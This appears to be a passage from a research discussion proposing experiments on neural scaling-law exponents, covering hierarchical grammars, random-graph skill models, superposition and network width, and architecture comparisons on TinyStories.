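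Artificial languages allow finer control. Cagnetta and colleagues note that researchers can vary γ and β independently in hierarchical grammars, so an experiment could hold one fixed, vary the other, and check whether α_D changes with it. Barkeshli and colleagues made the link probabilities in random graphs very unequal, but did not use a power law. On the graph of 8,192 nodes, α_D went from 0.75 to 0.74 and α_N from 1.03 to 0.93. They left power-law probabilities for later work, and a skill model predicts that the exponents would change in that case.

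The important variable for superposition is the width, m. One test is to train networks of the same depth but many different widths separately on stories, encyclopedia articles and computer code, and see whether the exponent in m stays near 1 or changes with the data. Reporting the result in terms of m would avoid arguments about which parameters to count. A stronger test would fix the width and push the token vectors closer together or further apart during training. If overlap causes the loss, the loss should change by the amount calculated from the squared overlaps.

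Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that deep architectures share an exponent on natural language. To test this, one could train a Transformer, a state-space model such as Mamba and a convolutional network on TinyStories at a dozen dataset sizes. Adding a Transformer whose features barely change during training would show how much of the exponent comes from feature learning. Bordelon and colleagues have made that comparison for images and simple functions, but the theories of language models still lack it.
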